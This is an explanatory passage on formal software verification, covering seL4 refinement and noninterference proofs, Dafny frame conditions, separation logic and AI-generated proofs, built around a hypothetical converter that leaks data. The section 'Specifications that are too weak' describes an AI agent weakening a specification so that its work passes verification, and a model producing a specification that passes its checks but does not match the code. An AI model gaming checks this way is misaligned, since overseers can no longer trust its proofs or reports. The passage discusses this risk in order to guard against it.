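*C* is the code, *A* is the abstract specification, *s* is a starting state, and *e* is a sequence of events such as requests from programs and signals from devices. Each side of the formula is the set of states an observer might find after those events.

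For the image converter, the specification might allow only one final state, with a new JPEG at the target and every other file unchanged. The version that copies pictures to `shared/previews` ends in a different state, so no refinement proof for it can exist. This is true even if it copies only pictures containing a secret 128-bit number, because the formula covers every input.

A program that never finishes reaches no final state, so it would satisfy the formula trivially. Klein and colleagues also proved that every request to the kernel finishes and that the kernel never crashes.

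They worked with three descriptions of the kernel, written partly in Isabelle, a system for writing and checking proofs.

| Description | Size | How it treats the choice of the next program |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines of Isabelle | Any program that is ready may run, or none |
| Executable specification | 13,000 lines of Isabelle | The kernel searches its queues in order of priority |
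| Implementation | 8,700 lines of C | The same search, written for speed |

To connect two descriptions, the researchers defined which states of the more detailed one match which states of the simpler one. They then proved that whenever the detailed description takes a step from a matching state, the simpler one can take a step that makes the states match again. Because this holds for every step, the simpler description can match runs of any length that start from a matching state.

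The proof came to about 200,000 lines, including libraries and generated parts, or 23 for each line of C. It took about 20 person-years, nine of which went into general tools and methods. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. After one later change that affected less than 5% of the code, repairing the proof took about a person-year.

Before the proof of the C code began in earnest, student projects and work on a version for other processors had exposed 16 defects. The proof exposed another 144. Many were simple slips. For example, the interrupt controller returns the value 0xFF when no device needs attention, but one line of the kernel compared the result with NULL. Student projects are not a systematic test campaign, so these numbers probably make testing look worse than it is.

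### The "modifies" clause

A refinement proof excludes the extra copy only if the specification has a frame condition that protects the previews folder. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the programmer lists what a method may change, and the verifier treats everything else that already existed as protected.

Dafny's verifier reasons about objects in memory, so this version of the converter represents each folder as an object that maps file names to contents.

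```dafny
class Folder {
  var files: map<string, seq<int>>
}

function Jpeg(picture: seq<int>): seq<int>

method Convert(source: Folder, target: Folder,
               previews: Folder, name: string)
  requires source != target && previews != target
  requires name in source.files
  modifies target
  ensures target.files ==
    old(target.files)[name := Jpeg(source.files[name])]
{
  var picture := source.files[name];
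  target.files := target.files[name := Jpeg(picture)];
  previews.files := previews.files[name := picture];  // error
}
```

The verifier rejects the last line because `previews` is not in the `modifies` clause. As with effect types, putting the line inside an `if` would not change the result.

The `modifies` clause alone would let the method delete other files in the target folder. The `ensures` clause prevents that by requiring the folder to be unchanged except for the new JPEG.

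The check does not cover every effect. A Dafny method can read any object it has a reference to, and by default it can print to the screen without declaring that it does. A real converter would also have to call outside code to write to a disk, and Dafny accepts whatever the programmer declares about that code without checking it.

### The frame rule of separation logic

Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, builds the frame condition into every specification. The statement {*P*} *c* {*Q*} means that if the command *c* starts in memory that fits the description *P*, it runs safely using only that memory and any it newly allocates, and if it finishes, the result fits *Q*. The frame rule is then:

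if {*P*} *c* {*Q*}, then {*P* ∗ *R*} *c* {*Q* ∗ *R*}

The symbol ∗ means that the two descriptions apply to separate parts of memory. Under the rule, whatever was true of memory that the command does not use is still true afterwards. The rule also requires that *c* not assign to any variable that appears in *R*.

For the converter, *P* could describe the source and target folders, and *R* could be the statement that the previews folder is empty. A programmer who proves the honest converter correct using only *P* can conclude from the rule that the previews folder is still empty, even though the proof never mentions that folder. The copying version cannot be proved correct this way, because it uses a folder that *P* does not describe.

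Dafny and separation logic both require a proof about the converter itself, but seL4 can confine an unverified converter. Programs on seL4 act only through unforgeable references called capabilities. *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, 2011) proves that a running program can change only what its capabilities allow, and that in a suitably configured system it cannot gain authority beyond the limits set at the start. The paper notes that this result can serve as a general frame condition for systems built from several programs. A converter without write access to the memory that holds the previews could not alter that memory, whatever its code contained.

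The integrity proof took only about ten person-months, according to Murray and colleagues. The researchers proved integrity for the abstract specification and used refinement to extend the result to the C code.

### Noninterference and pairs of runs

Integrity limits what a program can change but not what it can learn or reveal. For secrecy, the usual condition is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. It requires that changing a secret input never change what an outsider sees:

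view(*p*, *s*<sub>1</sub>) = view(*p*, *s*<sub>2</sub>) for all *p*, *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub>

Here *p* is the public input, *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> are two possible secrets, and the view is everything the outsider can observe.

In the location leak, the public input is the picture and the secret is where somebody took it. JPEG has a baseline encoding, which stores the picture from top to bottom, and a progressive one, which stores a rough version first. Both can store exactly the same picture. Suppose the converter uses progressive encoding for photographs taken in France and baseline encoding for all others.

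| Run | Picture | Secret location | Encoding of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beach | Lisbon | Baseline |
| 2 | Beach | Lyon | Progressive |

Neither run alone can show a leak, because a harmless converter that always uses the baseline encoding would produce run 1, and one that always uses the progressive encoding would produce run 2. But no deterministic converter whose output does not depend on the location could produce both runs.

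Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term "hyperproperties" for conditions like this. An ordinary property, such as "never writes to the previews folder", is a set of acceptable runs, and a program satisfies it if every run of the program is in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable sets of runs, so a tester has to judge a program's runs together. Noninterference is one of the easier hyperproperties to test because two runs are enough to refute it.

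The practical test is to run the component twice, changing only the secret, and compare the results.

```python
def test_location_does_not_leak():
    lisbon = set_location(beach, 38.7, -9.1)
    lyon = set_location(beach, 45.8, 4.8)
    assert convert_bytes(lisbon) == convert_bytes(lyon)
```

The tester does not need to know what the correct JPEG looks like. But the two runs must have the same clock time, file names and random numbers, or the outputs may differ for harmless reasons. First running the converter twice with the same location will expose such differences. The comparison should also cover anything else an outsider can observe, such as network traffic and running time.

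Whether the test reveals this leak depends on which secrets the tester picks. Two countries picked at random from 200 have a 1% chance of including France. Converting the picture once for each country would certainly reveal the leak, but might not reveal one that depends on a secret set of coordinates.

To cover every pair of secrets, Murray and colleagues proved a form of noninterference for seL4. They divided the system into partitions, groups of programs that should exchange information only through approved channels. They proved that if two states of the machine look the same to one partition and match in everything allowed to influence it, they will still look the same to that partition after the next step, and therefore after any number of steps.

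The researchers found no leak that required a change to the existing C code, but several features were unsafe between partitions. For instance, seL4 deletes an object when the last capability to it disappears, so a program that gave up its own capability could learn whether another partition still held one. They closed this channel by requiring an extra copy of each shared capability, stored where no partition can delete it.

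### When the specification leaves a choice open

Refinement preserves ordinary properties because removing some of a program's possible runs cannot introduce a bad one. But it may not preserve secrecy, for example when the converter's specification allows either of two JPEG encodings for any picture.

| Secret location | Encodings the specification allows | Encoding the code uses |
|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | Baseline or progressive | Baseline |
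| Lyon | Baseline or progressive | Progressive |

The specification doesn't leak the location, because it allows the same two outputs for both locations. The code refines the specification, because it produces only allowed outputs. But the code uses the secret location to choose between them, so its output leaks whether the photograph comes from France.

Murray and colleagues avoided this problem by using a definition of secrecy that allows no open choices visible to programs. Their proof attempt exposed several places where the kernel made visible choices using internal data that the abstract specification left out. They had to make the specification more precise and repair the earlier proofs, which took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months.

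The result applied to 32-bit Arm processors. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification work, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm in August 2026.

### Programs and proofs written by AI

This kind of proof took 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C, an effort few projects could spare, but AI has greatly reduced the work required. By 2026, a language model combined with Isabelle's automation could prove up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4.

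AI systems have also verified software that people already use. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) presents proofs of security properties for the unmodified machine code of the library that implements the Signal messaging protocol. One of these properties is forward secrecy, which protects earlier messages if somebody later steals a key. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a proof checker can process. The proofs rely on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions, which people have to check for correctness.

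Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the method automatically turned existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs, into formal specifications. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a memory error. The work found hundreds of bugs that the original tests had missed.

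Proving that a program has no memory errors is valuable, but it would not rule out the converter's extra copy. The line that makes the copy uses memory correctly, so both versions of the converter could pass.

Other projects have had AI write the program as well as the proof. Lean (2026), the project behind a programming language and proof checker of the same name, describes how an AI rewrote the compression library zlib in that language. The new version passed the test suite, and the AI proved that

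decompress(compress(*data*, *level*)) = *data*

for all data that fit within the chosen output limit and for every compression level. This is the round-trip test from the XZ case, extended to every input. As with that test, passing it does not mean that nothing else happened. It does not even require compression, because two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it too.

Proof checkers can have bugs too. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the Lean project added more checkers after two investigations in August 2026 into flaws in its existing one. Claude, under close human supervision, wrote one of the new checkers in Lean and proved it consistent. Another, written in Rust, has a proof that it refines the Lean version's checking algorithm. Running both protects against a fault in either language's compiler. Diverse double-compiling also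 addresses this risk by using a second compiler.

### Specifications that are too weak

An AI that has to make the Dafny converter pass verification could delete the line that makes the extra copy. It could instead change one line of the specification to `modifies target, previews`, and the verifier would then accept the program with the extra copy. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) warn in *The proof is in the spec* that an agent rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove. Chaudhuri and colleagues guard against this by having people guide the writing of the specification and accepting only proofs of the approved version.

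A specification can also be too weak by accident. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company Runtime Verification sells verification services, give an example from the benchmark FaithformBench. An AI had to formalise the false statement that if 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>*x*+2</sup> = 51 (the correct answer is 45). The AI declared *x* to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5. Any conclusion follows from an impossible condition, so the false statement became provable. Likewise, if no picture could meet a converter's `requires` clause, the converter would pass verification whatever it did.

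Measured success rates depend heavily on whether researchers check only the form of a specification or also its meaning. Tolmach and Klaus cite these results:

| Task | Passed the formal check | Had the right meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Translate graduate-level mathematics into Lean | 89.5% | 60.5% |
| Describe real systems in the specification language TLA+ | Nearly 100% | About 46% |

In one TLA+ task, Claude had to describe how the database etcd implements Raft, a method for keeping copies of data consistent. It largely reproduced the specification in the original Raft paper, which passed every check but reflected little of etcd's code. Asking another model to review a specification helps only partly. In one study, language models judging specifications for Rust programs missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

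People make such mistakes too. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports a wrong rounding constant in the specification of libcrux, a verified cryptography library. Code that matched this specification exactly would round incorrectly. Symbolic Software is in a public dispute with Cryspen, the library's developer, but anyone can check the line in question.

### What a proof assumes

These errors support the main objection to formal verification, which is that a proof covers only the effects in its model and the requirements written in its specification. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the method but notes that formally verified systems can still have bugs, and that people use the phrase "formally verified" to mean many different things.

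Klein and colleagues conceded in 2009 that code proved against a faulty specification has the same faults. But they argued that the abstract specification is easier to examine than the C code because it uses simpler concepts and is a third the size when both are written in the same notation.

Proofs also force their authors to state what they take for granted. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions, including these:

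| Assumption | What could happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| About 1,200 lines of startup code are correct | The kernel starts in a state that the proof does not cover |
| About 340 lines of Arm assembly code are correct | Switching between programs goes wrong |
| The hardware matches the model | A faulty or altered processor ignores the kernel's limits |
| Devices with direct access to memory behave properly | A network card overwrites the kernel |
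| Secrets leak only through channels in the model | A program learns a secret by measuring time |

The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler was correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a later proof that the kernel's executable matches its C code. On processors that this proof covers, a compiler like Thompson's could not add a backdoor to seL4 without making the check fail.

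Timing is harder to deal with. Murray and colleagues explain that a program can delay the next partition by starting a request just before its turn ends. Programs can also affect each other's speed through the processor's shared cache, a small store of recently used data. The researchers argue that developers cannot close all such channels on ordinary modern hardware and can only reduce how much information passes through them. A proof whose model leaves out running time would not cover the half-second delay that exposed the XZ Utils backdoor.

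A stated assumption can still be hard to check. Murray and colleagues describe a hypothetical new processor with extra registers (small storage locations) that the kernel neither reads nor clears. One partition could leave a message in them for the next, and the secrecy proof might still hold because its model doesn't include those registers. Of the listed assumptions, only the general one that the hardware matches the model would cover this mistake.

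Still, auditors can start from the list. In 2026, seL4's developers examined code that the proofs don't cover in verified versions of the kernel, and fixed problems in unverified versions. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that the resulting release, 17.0.0, includes security fixes and that Anthropic had reported some of the problems. The audit concentrated on unproved code, so it did not test the verified part.
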